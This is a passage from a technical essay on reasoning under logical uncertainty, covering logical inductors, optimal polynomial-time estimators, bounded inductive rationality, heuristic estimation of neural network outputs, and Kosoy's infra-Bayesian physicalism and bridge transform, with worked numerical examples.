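- Before buying, it spends a limited number of steps checking which of its earlier statements the deductive process has settled. It shrinks its order if necessary, so that it never holds more than one unsettled share in total. If the check is too short to notice that a share has been settled, the trader counts it as unsettled, which only makes it buy less.

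Every statement is eventually settled, so the trader can always buy again later, and the number of shares it buys grows without limit. Its purchases are themselves a selection rule, so about a tenth of the shares it buys are in true statements. By the time it has bought 10,000 shares, it has spent at most $900 and about 1,000 of them are worth a dollar, so it is about $100 ahead. It may lose a finite amount at first, but its profit then grows without limit, which contradicts the criterion. A trader that sells shares rules out prices that are above 0.12 infinitely often, and the same argument works for any other margin.

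If every statement in the sequence is a theorem, the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 1, so the argument using this trader also proves provability induction. The algorithm doesn't need to take the pseudorandomness of the digits as an input, because if they are pseudorandom, the traders that bet on false patterns run out of money.

The result is about what happens as n grows, and it does not apply to P alone. The deductive process eventually includes a proof of the digit that P prints, and after that the price of "P prints 7" goes to 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so one could give "P prints 7" a price of 0.9 for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion.

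### Calibration, and prices about prices

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it considers 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Logical inductors have a version of this property. Suppose we have a sequence of statements that the axioms can prove or disprove, and the nth statement's price on day n is between 0.75 and 0.85 for infinitely many n. If the fraction of these statements that are true converges, its limit is in that range.

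The fraction of true statements might never settle. Suppose the first statement says that the digit at place Ack(1, 1) is even, the next 10 all say this about place Ack(2, 2), the next 100 about place Ack(3, 3), and so on. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each statement. But if the 1,000 statements in the fourth cluster are true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 statements are true, and if the next 10,000 are false, at least nine-tenths of the first 11,111 are false. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the fraction keeps returning to the range, or arbitrarily close to it. If the selection rule leaves enough time between statements for an efficient program to find out whether the last one was true, there is a stronger guarantee that the difference between the average price and the fraction of true statements tends to 0.

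The market is a program, so some of the statements it prices are about its own prices. Let c_n be the statement "the price of c_n on day n is below 0.8". As n grows, the price of c_n on day n tends to 0.8. Traders would buy if the price stayed clearly below 0.8 and sell if it stayed clearly above, so it ends up too close to 0.8 for any efficient trader to reliably predict which side it will be on.

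A statement's current price also comes to match its expected later price. Let f(n) be a later day, such as 2n, and let E_n be the expected value calculated from day n's prices. Then the difference between p_n(s_n) and E_n(p_f(n)(s_n)) tends to 0 as n grows. If day n's prices kept implying that the price of s_n would rise on average from 0.3 to 0.5 by day 2n, then 0.5 would already be the better price on day n.

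Self-trust is a stronger property. Let I be 1 if the price of s_n on day f(n) is clearly above some threshold q, 0 if it is at or below q, and a fraction in a narrow zone just above q. Let 1(s_n) be 1 if s_n is true and 0 if not. As n grows, any amount by which E_n(1(s_n) × I) falls short of q × E_n(I) tends to 0. Roughly, the market's probability on day n for a statement, conditional on its later price being above 95%, is at least about 95%. This is informative only if E_n(I) doesn't tend to 0.

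The narrow zone is needed because of statements like "my price on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the price on that day is exactly 0.5, the statement is false, so the market's current probability for it, conditional on that price, should be near 0. A rule with a sharp threshold would require that probability to be at least 0.5.

### Rates, running time and action

The theorems don't bound how long any of this takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function of a statement and a margin ε can give, for every provable statement and every ε, a day after which the price always stays above 1 − ε. With such a function, a program could decide whether any statement is provable, which is impossible for Peano arithmetic. The program would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin ε where the price is still at or below 1 − ε after the day the function gives. If the statement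 is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price has a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it tries one list of rational prices after another, checking each against every assignment of true and false to the statements in the firm's order. For 50 statements, that is about 10^15 assignments per list. Garrabrant and colleagues compare its role to that of Solomonoff's uncomputable prediction method, which was never practical but influenced practical methods. They suggest using only very fast traders in a limited field of reasoning and finding approximate prices by gradient descent, but whether this would work well is an open empirical question. The construction doesn't depend on polynomial time, so it can also produce a market that no linear-time trader can exploit, though the prices may miss patterns that only slower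 traders would find.

The framework can be extended to uncertainty about the physical world. For example, one market could price both statements about arithmetic and statements about bits in a webcam's images. Conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a statement t gives a logical inductor for the old axioms plus t. This is useful when t is consistent with the axioms. When t is refutable, its price tends to 0, and the prices conditional on it are not guaranteed to be reasonable. The theory therefore guarantees little about counterpossibles, which matter for an agent that asks what would happen if its own program gave a different output.

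Logical induction is still a standard reference point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses it after describing agents that cooperate only if they can prove a certain statement within a fixed resource limit. Such an agent treats a statement it almost proved the same as one it has no reason to believe, whereas logical induction allows intermediate degrees of belief.

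A logical inductor doesn't choose which questions to work on, however. An agent that urgently needs to know what P prints can't direct the market toward that question, whereas a physicalist agent can run P on its own computer. The market also doesn't recommend actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proposes a criterion for action that likewise doesn't require logical omniscience. The agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis about its rewards infinitely often, and follow those whose predictions of high reward prove correct. Agents with limited computing power can satisfy this criterion.

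## Other ways to assign credence to unproved statements

A logical inductor's prices converge to a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories. Older work studies what conditions such a distribution should meet. In the 1960s, Haim Gaifman proposed that the probability that F(n) holds for every n should equal the limit, as m grows, of the probability that F(n) holds for every n up to m. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and three colleagues added the condition that, roughly, every sentence that could be true has a positive probability, and they proved that some distributions meet both conditions.

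Under these conditions, evidence can confirm a general law. Suppose "all ravens are black" has prior probability 0.01, and the chance that the first thousand ravens are all black is 0.02. After a thousand black ravens, the law has probability 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and further black ravens bring its probability closer to 1.

If an assignment satisfies Gaifman's condition and accepts enough axioms of arithmetic to decide every concrete calculation, it gives every true calculation probability 1. By the condition, it also gives probability 1 to every true "for all" statement about such calculations, and repeating this step extends the result to every true statement of arithmetic. No program can compute such an assignment, or even make guesses that eventually settle on it. Logical inductors avoid this problem by violating the condition. If a program runs forever but the axioms can't prove that it does,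 the probability a logical inductor assigns to "it halts" stays positive in the limit, although the probability of "it halts within m steps" goes to 0 for each fixed m.

Abram Demski's logical prior, from 2012, builds a theory at random. It draws one sentence after another, favoring short ones, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those it already has. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up in the theory. Suppose the only sentences are s, t and "not both s and t", and each draw picks s half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Any two of the three are consistent, but all three are not, so the procedure rejects whichever comes up last. The sentence s comes up last with probability 1/6, so its probability is 5/6, and the other two have probability 7/12 each.

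If the theory contains the axioms of arithmetic, "P prints 7" can be added only if the digit is 7. The prior is therefore logically omniscient. A program that approximates it can be uncertain about P until it finds the contradictions, but the definition doesn't constrain the program's probabilities before then. Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 with a proposal for reasoners with limited deductive capacity. Such a reasoner assigns probabilities to a limited set of sentences, and these probabilities only have to respect the logical relations that the reasoner can work out.

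### Credences that a program could compute

One response is to keep the Bayesian axioms but demand only what a computer could do in principle. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Josiah Lopez-Wild argues that real agents are not bound by norms that no Turing machine could follow. He therefore requires an agent's probability function to be computable, meaning that a program can approximate its values to any desired accuracy.

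His main theorem is that, on nearly all the spaces statisticians normally use, a computable probability function is countably additive, meaning that the probability of a union of infinitely many disjoint sets is the sum of their probabilities. This rules out a lottery that Bruno de Finetti thought a rational person could believe in, where every whole number has the same chance of winning. Each number would have probability 0, but the set of all numbers would have probability 1. A program that computed these probabilities would read a set as a list of yes or no for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Given the set of all numbers, it would have to output an answer near 1 after reading finitely many entries, all of them yes. But some finite set begins with the same entries, so the program would give it the same answer, even though its probability is 0.

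The restriction doesn't help with P, because a Turing machine with enough time can run P, and Lopez-Wild sets aside limits on time and memory so that his norms apply to every agent.

### Estimates that no efficient algorithm can improve

Kosoy's earlier approach limits computation time and is purely probabilistic. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy 2016, with Appel joining as co-author in a later revision) motivates it with a bet. A car passes with the license plate 7614829, and a friend who is just guessing offers 10 to 1 odds that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers near that size are prime. Ruling out divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 raises the estimate to 0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 22%. The bet breaks even at 1/11, about 9%, so betting that the number is prime is worthwhile, although the bet loses in this case because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

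Anyone can settle this bet in a predictable amount of time. Kosoy is less sure that it makes sense to assign a probability to "there are no odd perfect numbers", which might stay open forever. She also objects that earlier methods of assigning probabilities to sentences either need an extremely large or impossible computation, or have much weaker properties to justify calling the numbers probabilities.

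Her alternative assigns estimates to a class of questions, together with a distribution D_k over the questions of each size k. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator A, which must run in time polynomial in k, is optimal if every other polynomial-time estimator B satisfies

E[(A − f)²] ≤ E[(B − f)²] + ε(k),

where the average is over D_k and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial. Other versions of the definition allow ε to shrink more slowly. In ordinary probability theory, the conditional expectation has the smallest squared error among all functions of the available information. Here, limited computation takes the place of limited information.

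For example, suppose D_k selects a random k-digit number n, and the question is whether the nth digit of pi is a 7. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, always answering 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Always answering 0 gives 0.10, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. If no efficient algorithm can find any pattern in the digits, the constant 0.1 is optimal. Kosoy proves a similar result under the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. For such functions, one can construct yes-or-no questions about the input for which the constant 1/2 is optimal, even though the output is known.

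Optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are well calibrated, add up for mutually exclusive answers, and multiply for suitably independent questions. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average. They can also give meaning to some counterpossibles. If it is hard enough to tell that x lacks a property M, the estimate for "x has property L, given that it has M" is well defined even when x doesn't have M.

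The result depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Suppose D_k always picks place 10^k, making it the only question of each size. Then for every k, either the estimator that always answers 0 or the one that always answers 1 is exactly right, depending on whether the digit is a 7. An optimal estimator has to do almost as well as both of them at every k, so it has to get essentially every digit right. If no efficient program can do that, no optimal estimator exists. To get 0.1 for P, one first has to decide which class of questions P belongs to and how often each of them comes up.

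Kosoy proves two general existence results for a weaker version of optimality. Every problem has an optimal estimator if the estimator may consult an advice string that depends only on the question's size. The advice is the best short program for questions of that size, which may be very slow or even impossible to find. If a program can efficiently generate questions along with unbiased estimates of their answers, the estimator needs no advice beyond what the generator uses. It tries all short programs on a batch of these examples and uses the one with the smallest squared error.

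### Testing promises instead of rating beliefs

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, drops the distribution over questions and rates an agent by its choices. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The criterion has two parts:

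- The agent doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- The agent covers every hypothesis in some class, such as all those that a program can compute within a given time limit. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total of reward minus promise over these tests must fall without limit in the rounds where the agent rejects it.

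Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a certain payment x_t or a bet that pays the binary digit of pi at place 2^t. One hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and promises x_t. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x_t. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so its estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same holds for every other promise below 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate in the long run, it must earn the larger of x_t and 0.5 on average. To do this, it must bet when x_t is below 0.5 and take the payment when x_t is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

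The argument never assigns a probability to a digit. The agent also never has to estimate the reward it would have received from an option it didn't choose, which is useful when the reward depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice. But the criterion doesn't ensure that the agent's estimates for related statements are consistent with each other, as a logical inductor's are. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could ensure this.

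They construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. In round n, hypothesis i also receives an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, so none is permanently excluded, but the allowance per round approaches zero. Over the first million rounds, hypothesis 1 receives about 14.4 in total. If it keeps promising 0.9 for a bet that pays 0.5 on average, it loses 0.4 per test on average, so the allowance covers roughly 35 tests.

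The agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it tests, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the same amount of time isn't enough. The main weakness is that all the guarantees apply only in the long run. An agent that satisfies the criterion may turn down a good bet on P if it hasn't seen such a bet before. It also learns to maximize only the current round's reward, regardless of how that affects later rounds.

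### Best guesses from incomplete arguments

Someone who has to estimate one quantity today needs a different kind of method, and mathematicians often have one. For example, to estimate how many numbers x up to N are prime along with x + 2, they start from the fact that about 1 in ln N numbers is prime. They multiply the chances for x and x + 2 to get 1/(ln N)², which gives an estimate of N/(ln N)². Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the step of multiplying the chances the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until somebody gives a reason why they are related.

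New reasons can change the estimate. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with similar corrections for 3, 5 and the other primes, this raises the estimate by about 32%. If we use the density of primes at each x instead of at N, the uncorrected estimate for pairs below a million is about 6,250 and the corrected one is about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169. But the presumption provides no way to detect a large error. The same first step also predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes that differ by 1, and there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

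Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a mathematical quantity and any set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of its value. They call this program a heuristic estimator. With no arguments about P, a reasonable guess for "P prints 7" would be 0.1. They list six properties the estimator should have, including that its estimates add up correctly, that it accepts proofs, and that irrelevant arguments don't change the result. They knew of no estimator with all six.

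One of their examples shows why this is difficult. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. An estimator that takes the midpoint of the proven bounds gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These always sum to 1, but the estimates sum to 2. Under the presumption of independence, each gets 1/4. An infra-Bayesian agent with no other knowledge would keep the whole range from 0 to 1 for each.

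Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse, for example by revealing only one of two correlations that cancel each other out. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* therefore explores a different requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, but finds no satisfactory formal version. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), studies related requirements for estimates about logical circuits.

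In 2025, the Alignment Research Center turned to a more measurable goal. Its *Competing with sampling* presents the conjecture that, for any type of neural network or other parameterized function, some estimator can achieve a squared error no larger than that of random sampling in the same amount of time, given the function and a short explanation of its structure. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer, the estimator has to do this on average over many related questions. It also has to be "mechanistic", a term that has no formal definition yet. Roughly, the estimator may not assume that behavior it hasn't examined resembles behavior it has.

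Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference by estimating the average of the Liouville function, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest, over the numbers up to 2^30. Suppose 1,000 computed values add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could start at 0, on the presumption that the values are balanced and unrelated, and add only the known values' contribution to the average, which is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, so this estimate is roughly a thousand times more accurate than sampling.

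Mathematicians proved long ago that the values are balanced. They had only presumed that the values are unrelated, but the Riemann hypothesis implies that the sum of the first N values grows little faster than the square root of N, which is the part that matters here. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

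The strongest result so far is about neural networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a particular network's average output over random inputs without running any input through it. Layer by layer, their algorithm tracks the means and correlations of the neurons' activity, along with some higher-order statistics that measure departures from a bell curve, and ignores the rest. For a network of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². The new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε is no larger than about 1/n. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions. In experiments on more standard networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm beat sampling at amounts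 of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

Random weights contain no learned structure, so these networks don't test whether an estimator can use an explanation. The Alignment Research Center had no nontrivial example of this kind that it fully understood. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on language models with one to four layers, in which methods that run specially chosen inputs through the model did better than methods that extrapolate from its internal activity.

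### What each approach rates

These approaches differ most in what they rate and in the resources they assume.

| Approach | What it rates | Resources it assumes | Sets of probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence priors | Beliefs about every sentence | Usually more than any program has | No |
| Computable Bayesian epistemology | Beliefs | A computer with no limit on time or memory | No |
| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Estimates for a class of questions | Polynomial time, often with advice | No |
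| Bounded inductive rationality | Choices, with an estimate of each reward | Slightly more time than the hypotheses it tests | No, and it needs no probabilities |
| Heuristic estimation | Estimates of single quantities | An efficient program and a supply of arguments | No |

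## First disagreement: can one probability distribution describe unknown outputs?

None of the approaches in that table describes an unknown output with a set of probabilities. Kosoy argues that a physicalist agent must do so, because asking whether the universe runs a program is meaningful only if there is Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. In her example, we already know the answer to 2 + 2, so the universe always counts as running that sum under her theory. She holds that something similar happens whenever an agent assigns precise probabilities to the outputs, even if it considers 0 and 1 equally likely. This is less obvious, but we can check it by hand for a single program.

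### Changing the output while the world stays the same

If the universe runs a computation, something physical depends on the output. Kosoy told AXRP's Daniel Filan that a computation runs when the counterfactuals in which it gives different outputs look physically different. If they look the same, we can't be sure that it runs. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines a probability.

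Suppose the list contains only Q, so a computational universe is just Q's output, 0 or 1. The physical world is a lamp that is either green or red. The agent knows nothing about Q's output, but its hypothesis connects the output to the lamp's color.

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| If Q outputs 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If Q outputs 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The bridge transform attaches a set to each pair of an output and a color. The set has to contain the output in the pair, so here it is {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. We can call Q "run" if the set has one element and "not run" if it has two.

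To decide which contributions on these triples to allow, Kosoy and Appel use a test that changes the output. With two outputs, there are four rules for changing them: leave them alone, swap them, make them all 0, or make them all 1. For each rule, we do the following:

1. Change the output in every triple according to the rule.
2. Delete every triple whose new output is not in its attached set.
3. Drop the attached sets, which leaves a contribution on pairs of an output and a color.

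A contribution belongs to the bridge transform if applying any of the four rules to it gives a result in the original hypothesis. The idea is that if the world leaves both outputs open, we can change the output without changing anything physical, so the hypothesis has to allow the changed pair too.

This contribution passes the test:

| Output of Q | Outputs left open | Lamp | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
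| 0 | 0 only | green | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | green | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | red | 0.1 |

If we leave the outputs alone or make them all 0, we get output 0 with mass 0.9 on green and 0.1 on red, which is what the hypothesis predicts for output 0. If we swap them or make them all 1, the first row disappears, and the other two rows give output 1 with mass 0.2 on green and 0.1 on red. The hypothesis predicts 0.2 on green and 0.8 on red for output 1, but the smaller mass on red is also allowed because removing mass from a member always gives another member.

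The total mass on "not run" in this example is 0.3, the most any member of the transform can have. Let u be the mass on "not run" with a green lamp. The triples that contribute to u survive under every rule, because both outputs are in their sets. Under the rule that makes all outputs 0, u can be at most 0.9, and under the rule that makes them all 1, it can be at most 0.2. So u is at most 0.2, the smaller of the two predictions for green. The same argument limits the mass on "not run" with a red lamp to 0.1, so the total is at most 0.3.

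In general, the greatest mass on "not run" is the overlap of the two predictions, which equals 1 minus their total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. This is Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.6. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves it by constructing a member like the one in the table and showing that no other member puts more mass on "not run". The result gives only an upper limit, and the transform also contains distributions with all of their mass on "run", so the chance that the world runs Q can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.

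A simple mechanism could produce these numbers. With probability 0.7, somebody runs Q and sets the lamp to green for 0 and red for 1. Otherwise, they ignore Q and pick green with probability 2/3. The lamp is green with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9 if Q outputs 0, and 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 if Q outputs 1. Proposition 2.5 shows that no mechanism of this kind can run Q with a probability below 0.7. The probability could be higher, for example if somebody runs Q every time but uses a faulty lamp.

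Proposition 2.7 also restricts the attached sets. A physical state can leave an output open only if the hypothesis assigns positive mass to that output and state together. In the first section's example of a coin and a screen, only a dark screen leaves both outputs open, so the weight on "not run" is at most 0.5, the same bound that Proposition 2.6 gives. In the lamp example, either color can occur with either output, so Proposition 2.7 alone would allow a weight of 1 on "not run".

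The test depends on whether anyone could tell the two outputs apart by looking at the world, however small the physical difference is. Suppose a dial stands at exactly 0.5 if Q outputs 0 and slightly higher if Q outputs 1. The distance between the two predictions is 1 as long as the positions differ, and it drops to 0 when they coincide. Such jumps require infinitely many possible positions, because with finitely many physical states the bridge transform changes continuously with the hypothesis.

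The number of times the world runs Q also makes no difference. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking what would count as a second copy. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies, but a single computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, and there is no clear line between the two cases.

### When the agent gives each output a probability of one half

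Now suppose the agent gives each output of Q a probability of exactly 0.5. Its hypothesis contains one full distribution and everything we can get by removing mass from it. For a member of the bridge transform, let R be the total mass on "run" and U the total mass on "not run".

When we make all outputs 0, the triples that survive are those with the set {0} or {0, 1}. They now all have output 0, and the hypothesis allows at most 0.5 there. The mass on {0} plus U is therefore at most 0.5. In the same way, the mass on {1} plus U is at most 0.5. Adding the two inequalities gives

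2U + R ≤ 1.

A full distribution has U + R = 1, so U must be 0 whatever the lamp does. Even if the lamp is broken and always green, every full distribution in the transform assigns probability 1 to Q running.

The same problem arises with other probabilities and longer lists of programs. If the agent gives output 1 a probability of 0.9, the two limits are 0.1 and 0.9, which still add up to 1. In general, the total mass on the sets that contain a given computational universe can't exceed that universe's probability. If we add up these limits over all universes, the mass on a set with k members counts k times, and the total is at most 1. A full distribution has a total mass of 1, so it can use only sets with a single member, and the world then settles the output of every program on the list.

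Kosoy writes that all programs are "more or less" always running, and the qualification is needed because of the members with missing mass. With the broken lamp, one member has U = 0.5 and R = 0, so half of its mass is missing. Suppose the agent loses 10 if Q doesn't run and 4 if it does. The full distributions give an expected loss of 4, but this member gives 5, so Murphy picks it. If the agent lost 6 when Q ran, Murphy would pick a full distribution instead. The members with missing mass matter only when the agent loses more than twice as much if Q doesn't run as it does if Q runs. Total ignorance about Q would give an expected loss of 10 in both cases.

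Ranges of probabilities fall in between. If the chance of a 1 is between a and b and the lamp ignores Q, the same two inequalities show that a full distribution can give "not run" a probability of at most b − a.

| Chance that Q outputs 1 | Greatest weight on "not run" in a full distribution |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 |

So an agent can't avoid the problem by using a narrow range instead of a single number. The agent that used a sample of other digits to put P's chance of printing a 7 between 0.08 and 0.12 has to be at least 96% sure that the world settles whether P prints a 7. This is a problem for the theory as well as for single distributions.

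### What a probabilist can reply

A probabilist can reply that logical induction was never meant to describe which programs the universe runs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as an early attempt to develop an analog of Solomonoff induction that incorporates mathematical uncertainty. A probability of 0.1 for "P prints 7" can serve that purpose well whether or not any machine ever runs P. Kosoy doesn't dispute this. She told Filan that physicalism adds nothing to our understanding of logical uncertainty as such. In her view, infra-Bayesianism addresses logical uncertainty to some extent, and does so better when the agent also has a computer to run programs on. Physicalism then applies the resulting notion of logical uncertainty to agents that are part of the world.

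Kosoy's argument therefore applies only to agents that need to know which computations the universe runs. A physicalist agent needs to know this to evaluate its loss, which depends on those computations, and to locate itself in the world. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if, under that hypothesis, the world runs the agent's program with a red room as input. Here the unknown output is the agent's own action, and assigning it a precise probability causes the same problem. An agent doesn't need to know which computations the universe runs if its loss depends only on its own observations and its hypotheses describe those observations directly.

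A probabilist who does want the notion could define it differently. Suppose she gives each output of Q a probability of 0.5 and accepts the same predictions for the lamp. Conditioning on each output gives back (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), and the distance between them is 0.7, as before. So a single distribution can contain the information that the test needs, but the bridge transform's method of extracting it fails.

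Under this alternative, the probabilist can condition on an output only if it has positive probability. Once she has run Q and seen a 1, she can no longer ask what the lamp would do if Q output 0, even though something physical depends on Q in exactly this situation. A logical inductor would have the same difficulty, since its prices conditional on a refuted statement may be unreasonable.

Correlations can also mislead her. Suppose she gives each output of Q and of another program, M, a probability of 0.5 and thinks the two programs agree with probability 0.9. A screen shows M's output, and nobody runs Q. The screen shows 1 with probability 0.9 conditional on Q's output being 1, and with probability 0.1 conditional on its being 0. The distance between the two distributions is 0.8, so Q seems to be running most of the time. She can correct this by holding M's output fixed while she varies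 Q's. But she can't do this with Q and N, which always print opposite digits, because fixing N's output also fixes Q's. A probabilist would have to add a rule for deciding which outputs to hold fixed. The bridge transform handles this case without such a rule because the sets it attaches contain whole computational universes.

### Whether it is a fact about the world that a program runs

The argument for Knightian uncertainty is only as good as the notion of a realized computation. One reason to doubt that notion is that whether a computation counts as realized depends on how much detail the physical description includes. Suppose a machine runs Q and then tosses a coin, showing Q's output after heads and the opposite digit after tails. If the physical state consists only of the screen, both digits are equally likely whatever Q outputs, so the distance between the predictions is 0 and the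 weight on "not run" can be as high as 1. If the state also includes the coin, the screen and coin together determine Q's output, so the distance is 1 and the weight must be 0.

Kosoy and Appel use a similar example, and they don't regard the difference as a contradiction. The coarse description leaves open whether Q is running, and the detailed one narrows this down to "run". They prove that more detail can only narrow the possibilities. They also prove that a detail has no effect on which computations are realized if we can fill it in without knowing anything more about the programs, as with the color of the desk under the screen.

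A harder problem is that whether a computation counts as realized also depends on what the agent knows. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the world can leave 7 × 9 open only if nobody has ever worked out the product on a working calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. None of this happens in a universe that contains only a motionless rock. But an agent that knows 7 × 9 = 63 gives no mass to universes with any other answer, so by Proposition 2.7 its hypothesis about the rock can't leave any other answer open. The product therefore counts as realized there too, and "realized" seems to mean just "known to the agent".

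Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent's memory is a physical record of the fact. This is more plausible than it may seem. A physical state can be a complete history of the universe, so a record that appears late in that history also counts.

This works for universes that contain the agent, but the universe with the rock contains no such record. The missing record may not matter for decisions, because Kosoy told Filan that an agent can more or less ignore a world in which it doesn't exist. But it does matter for whether realization is objective, which Kosoy and Appel leave open. They think this question is important for alignment, because an AI and its user can minimize the same loss only if they agree on which facts are realized. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which uses the original definitions, calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

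### A revision in which programs can fail to run

In the original theory, the transform always leaves open the possibility that more programs are running. This puts an unwelcome limit on what an agent can care about. Let H be a harmful simulation that ends by printing 0 or 1. The agent knows nothing about the output, loses 10 if the world runs H, and loses nothing otherwise. It can unplug the only computer that would run H. Afterward, nothing in the physical world depends on H, so "not run" can have a weight of 1. But the transform still contains distributions with all their mass on "run", and Murphy picks one of those. The expected loss is 10 whether or not the agent unplugs the computer, so it has no reason to do so.

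The original agent's loss therefore can never fall as the world settles fewer facts about computations. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, no outcome can be worse than seeing neither or better than seeing both. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome. No world can be worse than nothing at all, although people can easily imagine such worlds. Kosoy and Appel found this odd, and one of their suggestions was that humans might not be perfect physicalists.

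Kosoy later worked out a revision without the principle, which Ogren published in April 2025. A hypothesis is now a set of contributions on pairs of a computational universe and the set of universes that the world leaves open. It has to meet two conditions:

- Each universe must belong to the set attached to it.
- If we change the universes by any rule and delete the pairs that no longer match, the result must still be in the hypothesis.

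The original theory also required the bridge transform to leave such a hypothesis unchanged, which forced the hypothesis to include every smaller set as well. The new conditions allow a hypothesis under which some program definitely doesn't run.

Kosoy interprets the new requirement as two rules. The first is that if the output of one program determines whether another runs, the first program has to run too. Suppose a server starts M exactly when Q outputs 1. If the world left Q's output open, we could change it from 1 to 0 and keep the attached set the same. M would then be running although Q output 0, which the hypothesis excludes. So the world has to settle Q's output, even if nobody displays it. If Q has more than two possible outputs, the world may have to settle only part of the answer, such as whether the output is 1.

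The second rule is that if two programs are logically equivalent, the world runs either both or neither. Let Q′ be a program that computes Q's output with a different formula. If the hypothesis gives no mass to universes in which Q and Q′ disagree, the attached sets can't contain such universes, so a set that settles one output also settles the other. The rule applies only to equivalences that the hypothesis already includes, so an agent that hasn't discovered that Q and Q′ are equivalent can still believe that only one of them runs.

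To get such hypotheses from a physical theory, Ogren defines the conservative bridge transform. It keeps only the maximal members of the original transform, meaning those that would no longer belong to it if we added mass or moved any to a larger attached set. It then adds whatever the second condition requires, along with mixtures and contributions with less mass. Kosoy describes the result as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. For the lamp, every full distribution now gives exactly 0.7 to "run" and 0.3 to "not run". In the example with H, the expected loss falls from 10 to 0 when the agent unplugs the computer.

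A drawback is that learning more can now add possibilities instead of only removing them. Ogren gives a counterexample with two computational universes and a single physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the computation is certain that the world doesn't settle the computation's output, but becomes certain that it does after learning the output. Under the original transform, the agent would have started with both possibilities and ruled one out.

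This makes the problem of objectivity worse. Suppose a screen shows Q's output, and one agent has proved N = 1 − Q while another knows nothing about N. The first agent concludes that the world settles N's output whenever it settles Q's. The second agent does not rule this out under the original transform, but under the conservative transform it becomes certain that the world leaves N's output open, so the two agents contradict each other about the same screen.

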